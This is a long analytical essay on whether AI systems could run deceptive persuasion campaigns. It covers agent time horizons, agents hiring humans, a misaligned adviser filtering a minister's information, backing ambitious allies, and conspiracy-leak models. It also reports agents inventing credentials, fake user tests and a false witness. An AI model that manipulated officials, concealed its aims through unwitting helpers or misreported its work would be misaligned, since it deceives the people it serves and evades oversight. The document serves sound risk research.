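Phishing software already combines research, writing and sending, but it finishes in minutes and the target does not have to reply. The agent in the romance experiment kept one relationship going for a week, following a daily plan that people had written. The Mythos 5 agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test came closest to carrying out a whole campaign, but its attempt lasted less than two days and failed.

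METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, to measure how long each task takes. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, was a few minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

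The hours refer to a skilled person's labour, so they cannot be compared directly with the length of a campaign. A month of deception might take only 16 hours of writing and planning, with long waits in between. But software tasks have a clear goal and involve no one who might become suspicious. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a campaign in which each stage depends on the one before. If each of ten stages succeeds nine times in ten, the whole campaign succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A failed step is usually harder to retry than in programming, because a minister who has caught a persona lying will remember it.

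Ratliff's experience suggests what could go wrong in a deception lasting months. In mid-2025 he and a Stanford student began building a company staffed by AI agents. The agent acting as chief executive, Kyle Law, could find hundreds of investors and send each a tailored email within about 15 minutes, though some of the addresses were wrong. But the agents did nothing until an email or a calendar alert prompted them, and then had trouble stopping. When left to discuss their weekend hikes, they kept replying to one another until the account ran out of credit.

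Their memories caused a more serious problem. When Ratliff asked Kyle about its background, the agent made up a degree from Stanford and jobs at two start-ups. The conversation was saved in Kyle's memory, a document that later grew to about 300 pages, and Kyle repeated the story from then on. That could help a deceiver, since a persona that looks up its old lies is less likely to contradict them. But the agents also told Ratliff about tests with 200 users that had never taken place. A campaign needs separate records of what the target has heard and what has really happened. If an agent wrongly records that the minister's office has received the letters, its later plans will depend on a step it never completed.

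The agents were also easy to fool. When a stranger wrote to an agent as if they had once taken a trip together, the agent would agree, add details of its own and store the trip as a memory. The agents gave away private company information too, unless their instructions forbade it. An investigator who suspected a persona could exploit both weaknesses.

These are one journalist's anecdotes, and Ratliff's setup was crude. He stored memories in a single long document, which he admits is a poor method, and he switched between models. Better scaffolds may avoid many of these failures. But the Mythos 5 agent, a stronger system, also kept carrying an error through its own summaries.

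There is especially little evidence on replanning. The romance agent overcame mild doubts from people who liked it and had little at stake. The Mythos 5 agent faced a specific accusation; it denied it and invented a witness, but did not convince the maintainers. Current systems can evidently change their plans, but no public case shows one regaining the trust of a person who had caught it in a serious lie.

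| Task | How far AI has shown it | Best evidence and main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Researching a target online | Against real people | Useful profiles in 88% of cases, but long profiles led to weaker emails in the larger trial |
| Writing a convincing first message | Against real people | 10% to 54% of recipients clicked, depending on the trial |
| Gaining trust by text for a week | Against real people | 22 volunteers who had agreed to chat, and one harmless request |
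| Imitating a voice or face for a short time | Against real people | Criminals use both, but people run the scams |
| Posting as many separate personas | Against real people | The Zurich accounts and the service Anthropic described, both with people in charge |
| Keeping a week-long scam hidden from content filters | Only in simulation | 250 conversations in which a model wrote both sides |
| Keeping several personas consistent for one careful target over months | Not shown | Existing networks mostly face passing readers |
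| Regaining trust after the target discovers a serious lie | Not shown | The Mythos 5 agent tried and failed |
| Getting a victim to hand over large sums without human help | Not shown | Scam bosses leave this stage to experienced people |
| Running a whole campaign alone for months | Not shown | The longest autonomous attempt described here lasted 34.5 hours |

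## Can an AI system get people to work for it?

AI agents have already advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and paid people to run errands. But the documented jobs are small, and humans usually set up the arrangement or approved the important decisions. An AI system running a long campaign would need more from its helpers, because it cannot visit an office, sign a lease or stand for election. It could find helpers in four ways.

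| Route | Why the person helps | What the system gains | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying strangers | Money | A body in the right place | Only the task |
| Attracting devoted users | Attachment to the system | Unpaid effort and someone to vouch for it | That they are helping an AI |
| Advising someone powerful | The advice is useful | That person's authority, staff and signature | Nothing about the system's aim |
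| Backing an ambitious person | Their own career | A public face, legal standing and perhaps an office of state | That an AI is helping them |

### Paying people who do not know the purpose

The freelance researcher who rang the minister's office knew only that a client wanted information. Other people might print the institute's report or rent the institute a room. Each job looks ordinary by itself, so the person doing it has little reason to refuse.

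RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, is the closest thing to a market for such work. AI agents can post jobs on it through software, and people apply. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 listings public on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the listings had attracted 50,953 applications. Applicants could see the task but not its purpose, and they couldn't reliably tell whether the employer was a human or an AI.

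Some people will do odd tasks for pay without an explanation. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, describes a listing that offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, and somebody did it. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for holding up a sign for two hours saying that an AI had hired them, although the employer was an artist trying out the site. Both tasks were harmless, so they don't show what people would do if a job seemed suspicious.

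It is unclear how many of the employers are AI agents. Of the 303 listings, 99 came through software channels, but a person may have told the software what to post. The site's own labels are no better evidence, since all 99 described the employer as human. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) found that 72 of 779 listings collected on 31 May were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, but those labels can't be checked against the public data either. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings.

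The number of completed jobs is also much smaller than the publicity suggests. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job advertisements in February. That figure probably counted places for workers, because a single listing can offer hundreds, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 in total. By Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown, workers had filled only about 295 of those places. In YeckehZaare's sample, employers had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings.

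A few reports describe agents dealing with workers directly. According to Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises a WIRED reporter's two days on a site where people offer to work for AI agents. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to take flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. He found this off-putting, and he earned nothing during his time on the site.

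Paid strangers could also replace some personas. Five of the 303 listings offered to pay for activity on social media, typically about $1 per person, and one had 500 places. Websites often detect fake accounts by how they behave, but these accounts belong to real people. A persuader could pay real constituents to write to the minister instead of inventing them. However, humans seem to have organised the clearest cases of abuse in the study, and the study did not measure whether the paid activity changed anyone's mind.

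### An AI agent as an employer

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, has let agents recruit employees. It gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna advertised for staff and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. Luna hired two full-time workers, and the shop opened on 1 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that another of the company's agents found a barista for a café in much the same way.

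Luna was a weak manager. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. In July another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded that this was not an issue. A campaign that depended on helpers arriving on time would quickly go wrong with Luna in charge.

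The arrangement also shows how much an agent may rely on the humans behind it. Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and legally employs the staff, who have guaranteed pay. The workers therefore had good reason to trust the job, whatever they thought of Luna. An agent acting secretly would need a person or firm to provide the same legal standing, and whoever did so might ask questions.

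The company also benefits from the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the company. This is a reason to be cautious about how independent Luna was, but the reports of Luna's forgetfulness are more credible because they come from a company that wants to show that AI can manage people.

### People who are attached to the system

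Someone who is attached to an AI system may work for it without pay, think of ways to help it and recommend it to colleagues. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that such helpers already exist, citing "AI psychosis", an informal term for people developing delusions or drastically changing their behaviour during long involvement with a chatbot. The essay claims that some of these people act in the AI's interests and damage their own lives in return for nothing more than a feeling of importance. It adds that religions struggle to convert adults, who already have competing beliefs, but that a god who answered prayers would convert them much more easily.

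The known cases give only limited evidence that an AI system can get people to work for it. In 2025 some heavy users of OpenAI's model GPT-4o published their chatbot's writings and posted prompts meant to recreate its personality in other models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT that August, so many users objected that the company restored it within days for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

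The protesters acted for themselves as much as for the model, since they wanted to keep something they enjoyed or relied on. No public evidence shows that GPT-4o organised them. Their success in August shows that attached users can pressure a company, but customers have also campaigned to save television programmes and soft drinks.

In a much more serious case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion, which encouraged him. But the plan was his own, and the judge who sentenced him found that he had been psychotic at the time. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, but this too was not a case of an AI directing a person.

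These cases cannot show how common such devotion is, because people who become intensely attached are more likely to post about it and journalists are more likely to report the cases that end badly. Some of those affected may have been ill or isolated beforehand, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot changed them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* accepts that the people affected so far are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that more capable models will attract others too.

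A campaign would also need helpers with particular skills. One commenter on the essay imagines several talented people becoming attached to a likeable AI, which need not be very clever. Because each of them trusts the AI, it can bring together people who might never have worked with each other otherwise. The commenter thinks even five people with different skills could achieve a lot this way, but doubts that the most useful recruits, such as engineers and security experts, are the people who become attached. Most of the devoted users the commenter had seen were older, and about four-fifths were women. This is one person's impression of who posts online, but no better figures are available on whether attached users have the skills or positions a campaign would need.

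### An adviser who chooses what a leader sees

A government minister already has a staff, a budget and the power to sack people. An AI system that the minister trusts can use all of these without recruiting anyone else. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how a system might gain that trust. In its example, a politician ignores an AI system's warning about an infrastructure bill. The state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician's popularity collapses. The system spends hours helping to limit the damage, and the politician listens the next time it disagrees.

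As the system proves useful, the politician also lets it sort messages, summarise reports and decide what needs attention. This gives it a second source of influence, because it can leave a critic's report out of the morning summary, or describe it unfairly, instead of having to win the argument. Colleagues may be no help, because they use the same system. In the essay's example, the chief of staff adds to the apparent evidence for the system's story by remarking that the old adviser has hardly been at work lately and has been leaving much of his work to his AI.

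The essay argues that careful checking takes time, so a politician who checks everything may get less done than a rival who simply trusts a very capable assistant. According to the essay, this pressure would make people in government believe AI systems even when they know the systems can be wrong.

There is good evidence that AI systems are getting this kind of access. The essay cites a January 2026 announcement by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, that the AI model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. It also reports that many legislative staff use AI to summarise bills. None of this shows that an AI has steered a leader towards the AI's own aims. The essay assumes a system that is already trying to deceive people, either because someone has secretly trained it to or because it seeks power. It also assumes that different copies and models cooperate, though it concedes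 that influencing many people at once would be harder without a shared memory.

A dishonest adviser would risk its reputation with each lie, as Claude did in the quiz experiment. But it could keep its good reputation for a long time if it was right about everything people could easily check and lied only about the rest.

### Backing an ambitious person

An AI system may not need to deceive an ambitious person to get their help. A politician who wants to win an election has good reason to accept speeches, research and introductions from a capable system. In return, the system gets a human ally who can appear in public, hold office and give orders.

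*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system should back many such people and give more help to those who make progress. If each had a 1 per cent chance of reaching a powerful position, and their chances were independent, a system backing 100 of them would have about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), without having to know in advance which one.

The candidates' chances are unlikely to be independent. Candidates in the same country depend on the same economy and public mood, so they may all fail in a stable period. This is a version of the objection that historical leaders owed their rise to circumstances. The essay replies that Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opening, and that an AI could also wait, or help to cause a crisis. Waiting is easy for a machine, but the right crisis may never come, or someone other than the AI's candidate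 may benefit from it.

Rivals could get the same help. Another commenter on the essay points out that seeking power over others is close to zero-sum. If every candidate has an excellent AI adviser, much of the advantage cancels out. The argument for backing many people is therefore strongest when the system is well ahead of those its opponents use.

No public case shows an AI system choosing an ambitious person and helping them gain power for its own ends. People in politics use AI to write speeches and messages, but the human chooses the goal. This route has the weakest evidence of the four.

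### Helpers have aims of their own

Anyone who acts through other people faces what economists call the principal–agent problem: the helper knows things the employer doesn't, and wants different things. A paid stranger may do the minimum and send a misleading photograph, and a devoted user may do something dramatic that doesn't serve the system's goals. People may also exploit an AI's weaknesses. Il Sole 24 Ore describes an experiment in which an AI ran a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, and the journalists talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

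The problem is worst with an ambitious ally. A politician who needs the system's help to win an election may, once in control of a ministry, prefer another adviser or switch the system off. The AI cannot sue the politician for breaking a secret agreement, and if it reveals the agreement it also reveals itself. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that AI surveillance would let future dictators control their subordinates better. That would help a ruler who already has power, but it would not keep the ruler loyal to the AI.

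Advising a leader avoids some of this, because a leader who doesn't know about the system's plan can't betray it. But the leader's own interests still limit what the system can achieve. The leader may agree with the system for months and then disagree about the one decision that matters to its plan.

### How many people can keep a secret?

Every extra helper who knows the plan is another person who might reveal it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives a simple model of this risk. If N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of exposing it in any one year, the chance of exposure within t years is

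L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)).

The term (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that nobody leaks in a year, so 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that at least one person does. Grimes uses this second figure as the average number of damaging leaks per year, and the rest of the formula turns it into a chance of exposure over the whole period. If p is 4 in a million and 1,000 people know the secret, the yearly figure is about 0.004 and the chance of exposure over ten years is about 4 per cent. If 100,000 people know, the yearly figure is about 0.33 and the ten-year chance is about 96 per cent.

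Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which lasted about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it. Grimes assumed that exposure had become at least 50 per cent likely by then, and that all of the agency's 30,000 staff knew about the programme. This gives a p of 4.09 in a million. Far fewer people actually knew, so the true figure was probably higher, but Grimes deliberately chose an estimate that favoured the conspirators. A scandal over forensic evidence at the FBI, with at most 500 people involved, gave a p about 60 times as high.

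PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) include objections to the model's equations and choice of numbers. The original equations were wrong for cases where the number of people keeping a secret changes, for instance as they die. They implied that the chance of the secret already having come out could fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced them with an integral that adds up the risk at each moment. The formula above, for a constant number of people, did not change.

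The formula still has an odd limit of one leak a year on average, so however many people know the secret, it cannot put the chance of exposure within a year above 63 per cent. This hardly matters for a small group. A more important weakness is that Grimes estimated p from three secrets that got out, since nobody can collect data on secrets that are still safe. That could make p too high, though he thinks his other assumptions more than compensate.

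Grimes modelled only leaks by people who know the secret, so people who do not know it do not count towards N. A human conspiracy must include at least one informed person, but an AI system that hires only uninformed strangers might include none. N would then be zero and the formula would give no chance of exposure, which is misleading because uninformed people can still disclose what they did. The researcher who rang the minister's office cannot reveal the plan, but can tell a friend about a strange client or answer honestly when someone asks who paid for the call.

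For such helpers, p in the formula has to mean the chance that something one of them says or does in a year leads to exposure. Nobody has measured this chance. The table shows how much the result depends on it, using Grimes's lowest and highest estimates and two invented values.

| Yearly chance per helper | Exposure within a year, 20 helpers | Exposure within a year, 100 helpers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million (PRISM) | 0.008% | 0.04% |
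| 245 in a million (FBI) | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 (invented) | 2% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 (invented) | 17% | 47% |

The PRISM figure probably greatly understates how likely hired strangers are to talk. Staff at the National Security Agency undergo security checks and risk prison if they talk. Somebody who earned €9 for walking in circles has not promised secrecy and has a good story to tell. The WIRED reporter took jobs on RentAHuman to write about them. An AI employer also can't check in person that a job is done, so it has to ask for evidence, which creates records. In YeckehZaare's sample, workers were asked for a photograph in 37 per cent of listings and for proof of identity in 31 per cent.

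On the other hand, a stranger who spends an hour on a dull errand may forget it, and may have nothing suspicious to report. Splitting a plan into many small jobs makes each helper less of a risk to the plan, but it gives the system more people to manage, and Luna managed a handful poorly.

Devoted users might keep quiet out of loyalty, though the best-known ones have published as much as they could. An AI that serves as a trusted adviser can almost entirely avoid the risk that helpers will talk. If it works only by choosing what a minister reads, it needs no hired helpers, and no human has to know its aim. Someone could discover the deception only by examining the system's records or by comparing what the minister saw with what people had sent.

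## Is there an upper limit to persuasive skill?

Persuasion almost certainly has some limit, because people can stop listening and some requests conflict with everything a person wants. People disagree about how close the best human persuaders already are to that limit. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group persuasion with election forecasting as tasks that have a high "irreducible error". They argue that chance makes most failures unavoidable, and that trained humans already avoid nearly all the rest. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at persuading people to act against their own interests.

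*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that this prediction is already false or soon will be. The experiments in which AI beat debaters and canvassers don't settle the matter, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of that kind. In an earlier study, models tried to talk people into giving up a £20 bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that people often donate to charity anyway. They admit they are unsure how much to allow for small human weaknesses such as limited patience. That could be a large concession, since patience matters a great deal in a campaign lasting months.

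### Ten words

Bryan Caplan's remark about ten words comes from a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The host, Rob Wiblin, had just agreed that there is a limit to how far even a superintelligent machine could manipulate people. Caplan's reason was that "words don't work that way", and Wiblin agreed with that too.

The idea is that a settled person's reasons for living have built up over decades, and ten words would have to outweigh all of them. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 20,000¹⁰ strings of ten words, or about 10⁴³, but that doesn't mean any of them would work. A chess player with only a king left cannot win, whatever moves they make. The persuader also cannot try out messages on Caplan until one succeeds, so it would have to search for the right one using an imperfect model of him.

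Caplan is very probably right, but his example combines a very short message, a single attempt and an act that almost nobody would agree to. A campaign need not ask for anything terrible at the start. In 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at his settlement in Guyana. Many, including some 300 children, had no choice, and armed guards surrounded the others. But most of the adults had joined a church known for its work on racial equality, then over several years had given it their savings and moved to a remote place where Jones controlled the news. He could not have brought them there with any ten words, and his influence came from a long series of smaller requests and from control over where they lived, both of which are ways of acting freely in the world.

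*My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion* concludes that bribery and blackmail, rather than talk, work best, and that AI will therefore "eventually become vastly superhuman at persuasion", since it could find out what each person fears and wants. This gives us reason to expect AI systems to have great influence over people, but not to think they could change people's judgement without limit.

### Skill and luck

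Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, argues that persuasion has a low skill ceiling. Noughts and crosses has a very low ceiling because any careful player can force a draw. Medicine and law have moderately high ceilings, while in chess and mathematics a tiny group is far better than everyone else. He thinks very high ceilings are rare and occur mostly where the rules are formal, success is easy to measure and chance plays little part. Social life has none of these features, and people also adapt and push back.

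He also doubts that anyone has shown extraordinary political talent. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, in one country, and there is no good example of anyone doing it repeatedly in quite different settings. They may have been the right people at the right moment. He says that once salespeople reach a fairly low level of skill, their success depends mainly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

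A simple model shows how luck limits a campaigner's success. Suppose luck alone decides a share *q* of contests between two campaigns, with each side equally likely to win. A perfect campaigner who wins all the other contests still wins only 1 − *q*/2 overall. If *q* is 0.8, that is 60 per cent. This win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare their strength. By comparison, the best chess programs lead the world champion by several hundred points.

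However, luck averages out over many attempts. A campaigner with a 60 per cent chance of winning each of 101 independent contests has about a 98 per cent chance of winning most of them. An AI system pursuing many small successes could therefore do very well with only a slight advantage in each. A system with accounts and a budget can also find the right customers and make many attempts cheaply. This helps little when it has to persuade a particular minister, because it can't switch to an easier target.

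Free action makes luck more important because a persuader planning a month ahead has to predict how the minister's staff, the newspapers and the adviser will react, and even the best political forecasters lose their advantage over longer periods. But it also makes luck less important, because the persuader can watch what happens and adjust, so it doesn't need to get everything right on the first day.

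One reply to Gietelink Oldenziel names Lyndon Johnson as a politician of extraordinary talent. Johnson dominated the US Senate in the 1950s, had little influence as vice-president, and then as president got the Civil Rights Act of 1964 through Congress. His skill seems to have been real, but it worked only when he held an office that gave him something to offer or withhold. This suggests that a very skilled AI persuader would still need resources, and that with them it might do much more than we would predict from its conversations alone.

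### The most persuasive leaders in history

The blogger nostalgebraist once doubted that anyone could be better at creating cults than the best cult leaders in history. In the blogger's view, an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but not a "super-Hubbard" able to win over people who would never normally join a cult.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the most extreme case observed is seldom the limit. If Socrates had assumed that the coldest day in Athens was as cold as anything could get, he would have been badly wrong. Physicists later used experiments and theory to show that there is a lowest possible temperature. Alexander argued that anyone who thinks the best persuaders so far have reached the limit likewise bears the burden of proof.

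Alexander also denied that Hubbard was the best example. He ranked Hitler higher, since Hitler joined a party of 55 people and became dictator of a great power. Some early listeners reportedly went to hear Hitler out of curiosity and then devoted themselves to his cause. Alexander ranked Muhammad higher still, making clear that he was comparing their ability to create movements, not their morals. Muhammad began with his family and friends and died as the ruler of Arabia. Alexander wrote that the level to worry about is the one above Muhammad's.

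Alexander's point about the burden of proof is fair, but the sequence of leaders is weaker evidence than it looks. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932, after Germany had fallen into a depression. The depression explains that rise better than any change in Hitler's persuasiveness. Alexander accepts that Hitler exploited existing discontent, but replies that there has been plenty of discontent throughout history and only one Hitler.

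That answer assumes that rare success requires equally rare skill. Suppose instead that success is the sum of skill and luck, which vary equally from person to person. About one person in 3.5 million is five standard deviations above average in success. We would expect a leader that successful to be about 3.5 standard deviations above average in skill (5/√2), as is about one person in 5,000. A country of 60 million would have about 12,000 people that skilled, and most would never become famous.

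The same model also counts against the sceptics. If most gifted persuaders never had a good opportunity, history has not shown what the most skilled of them could have done. Copies of one AI system could work in thousands of places at once, so some of them would probably have a good opportunity.

### Evolved suspicion

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think. If listeners had often believed things that harmed them, evolution would have favoured those who stopped listening, and communication would have broken down. So humans evolved to check what others tell them. They compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well.

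McKenna applies this to AI in *Sophistry on Steroids*. He thinks suspicion helps explain why propaganda and marketing usually have small effects, and finds it "far from obvious" that AI will ever be significantly more persuasive than humans. He thinks future technology may not help, because the obstacle is in the person being persuaded.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) supports Mercier's view. It compared places with better and worse radio reception in the 1930s and found that Nazi broadcasts increased antisemitic acts where antisemitism had long been common, but reduced them where it had historically been low. Even a government with a monopoly on broadcasting mainly strengthened views that people already held.

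These defences depend on the information a person has, and a persuader who is free to act can change that information. If someone has arranged for five other sources to agree, the minister who checks whether other sources agree will find those five. Nelson Hart had good reason to ask whether his new friends meant well, and for four months they gave him evidence that they did. Evolved vigilance therefore protects people much better against a stranger who only talks than against one who can arrange what they find when they check.

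People would probably be even less vigilant toward a trusted AI assistant, like the politician's assistant in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. This is compatible with Mercier's view, since it is sensible to check a source less often after checking it many times and finding it reliable.

One participant in the discussion of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that persuasive people had more surviving children, so evolution may already have brought humans close to the limit of persuasive skill, whereas there was no such selection for chess. But evolution can only modify what already exists. Cheetahs have been under pressure to run faster for millions of years, and a motorcycle is still faster. A human persuader also gets tired, forgets things and can be in only one place at a time. The participant had doubts about the suggestion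 too, and saw no good argument that an AI couldn't simulate a target, try out different approaches and repeat whatever worked. Others replied that AI can produce images, video and sound as well as words.

People have also evolved to resist persuasion, and that is the more serious difficulty for AI. But human suspicion evolved against human persuaders, who show nerves, contradict themselves and want things that other humans understand. It may be less effective against a system that does none of this. However, people may also be more suspicious of such a system because it is unfamiliar.

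### Small effects in election campaigns

Campaign experiments are the best measurements of persuasion outside the laboratory, and most have found very little effect. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 American field experiments on methods such as home visits, phone calls and letters. Its best estimate of their average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. However, contact long before election day sometimes changed opinions, though the change faded. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters.

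Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential election on 34,000 people. The average effects were small, and they varied little with the advertisement, the viewer's party or the time of year. McKenna cites later work by Coppock for the view that persuasion changes people's attitudes, but usually only slightly.

Small effects alone could mean either that persuasion has a low upper limit or that campaigners are not very good at it. The lack of variation between advertisements is better evidence for a limit, because the best ones should have done clearly better than the rest if skill mattered much. But that limit applies to short advertisements about famous candidates, with another campaign arguing the opposite. In typed conversations about policy, models beat the elite debaters by several points, the result Clark called superpersuasion,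 so the debaters had evidently not reached the limit in that setting.

The campaign results are even weaker evidence about what an AI free to act could do. A party may spend a few dollars on each voter and speak to them for several minutes, while the persuader in the minister's case works on one person for a month. Nobody has run a controlled experiment on persuasion that intensive. AI could also make it much cheaper to find voters who might change their minds, which is what made one of the exceptions expensive.

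### Combining styles and rehearsing

Mowshowitz considers it absurd to think that humans are near the limit. In *AI #92* he asks readers to imagine a system that starts by imitating the best human persuaders, whose skill is the minimum we know to be possible. Unlike them, it reads every signal correctly, has unlimited time to think, knows a vast amount and never makes an emotional mistake. It can also rehearse the conversation on simulated humans using Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that plays out many possible continuations and favours the moves that tend to turn out well. He writes that such a system would be "a persuasion monster", and that the only question is how soon it would come.

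One reader of *The Three AI Pills* proposed that a system could combine the styles of many gifted persuaders. How much it would gain depends on how far different people respond to different styles. Suppose there are ten styles and each works on 20 per cent of people. If a person's response to one style is independent of their response to the others, a system that always picked the right style would persuade about 89 per cent of people (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the same easily persuaded people respond to every style, it would persuade only 20 per cent.

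The evidence so far is closer to the second case. Personalising their arguments made Hackenburg and colleagues' models less than half a point more persuasive on average, and the 2016 advertisements affected different kinds of viewer about equally. But these experiments varied the content of a message more than the kind of person delivering it, so the argument could still be right about charm, authority or friendship.

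A persuader also has to know which style to use. If it guesses wrong, the target may be on guard when it tries another. Being free to act helps an AI because it can have someone else make the second attempt. A minister who has dismissed an emotional letter may still listen to a dry economist, without knowing that the same AI is behind both.

To estimate how much rehearsal could add, suppose the effects of possible messages on a target follow a bell curve, and the persuader tests some of them in simulation and sends the one that does best. The table gives the expected real gain over a typical message, in standard deviations, first for a perfect simulation and then for one whose errors vary as much as the real effects do.

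| Messages rehearsed | Gain with a perfect simulation | Gain with an equally noisy one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The noisy simulation still gives about 70 per cent of the benefit of a perfect one. But a thousand times as much rehearsal makes the best message only about one and a half times as good, so even unlimited time to think would not give an AI unlimited influence. This assumes that the effects of messages follow a bell curve. If a few messages had extremely large effects, a longer search would help more.

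Hackenburg and colleagues' method of choosing among drafted replies did little to make commercial models more persuasive, but it involved planning only one reply ahead. Planning a whole conversation might work better. A chess program can plan far ahead because it knows exactly what each move does. An AI trying to persuade a minister would have to plan with a simulation of the minister, which would differ from the real person in ways the AI could not see. Those differences would matter more with each further step of the plan.

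Mowshowitz's requirement that the system read every signal correctly may also be hard to meet. In one set of experiments, language models had to persuade a program that responded only to relevant information. The models did very well when they were told what the program knew and wanted, but worse than chance when they had to find out by asking. With real people, models did better than human persuaders in both versions of the task. They seem to have succeeded through good rhetoric, without working out what the other person was thinking. That may be enough for a conversation but not for a plan built around one person's loyalties.

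### Practice and feedback

Even if much greater skill is possible, AI systems may have no good way to learn it. A coding model can write a program, run the tests and find out within seconds whether it succeeded, and it can do this millions of times. A LessWrong contributor argues that models get almost no comparable practice with people. They learn from text how people behave, but not how to change what people do. Developers could hire many people for models to practise on, but that would be very expensive. They could also have models practise on other models, but that might teach them only how to persuade models.

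Small improvements in persuasiveness are hard to detect. Suppose the change in people's opinions during a conversation has a standard deviation of 20 points, and a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model is 1 point more persuasive. The developer would need roughly 16 × (20/1)², or 6,400, conversations with each version, according to a common rule for comparing two averages. That is much more work than running a test on some code.

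But 6,400 conversations is very few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Another contributor pointed out that chatbot companies already store huge numbers of conversations, including some in which a user starts out disagreeing and later writes that the chatbot has convinced them. A company could look for what tends to come before that statement. The data would be flawed, because users who say they are open to persuasion are not typical, and people are bad at judging how much their opinions have changed. Shops and advertisers have a better signal because they can record whether someone bought the product.

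Another commenter claims that models have become no more persuasive since GPT-4o, while readers have learned to recognise and ignore AI text. The experiments with debaters show that newer models can beat experts, but they included no older model for comparison, so they don't directly test the claim. They do show that a model can become highly persuasive without much special training, probably because persuasion relies on knowledge and fluent writing, which are also useful for many other tasks.

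Feedback is even scarcer when an AI system is free to act in the world. A conversation gives a result in fifteen minutes, but a campaign can take months to give one, and it may be unclear which of a hundred steps made the difference. There are also too few ministers for a system to practise on thousands of them. It could learn parts of the work separately, such as writing first messages that people answer, but it would have little practice in combining them. This limits how skill develops rather than how much skill is possible, so better simulations or faster learning could remove the limit.

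### Which limits still apply with free action

| Reason to expect a limit | What it limits |
|---|---|
| No ten words could make a settled person do something terrible | Only total control |
| Chance decides much of social life | Any persuader, especially one with a single target |
| People evolved to check what others tell them | Mainly talk, though a target who suspects staging is protected too |
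| Evolution has already perfected human persuasion | Probably neither talk nor free action |
| Election campaigns have small effects | Brief messages to large audiences |
| Models get little practice and slow feedback | Any persuader for now, and long campaigns most of all |

Chance and lack of practice are the strongest reasons to doubt that an AI system could reliably turn a particular minister against a particular adviser. Both make it less likely that any persuader, human or AI, could count on success, so neither shows that a human team would do better.

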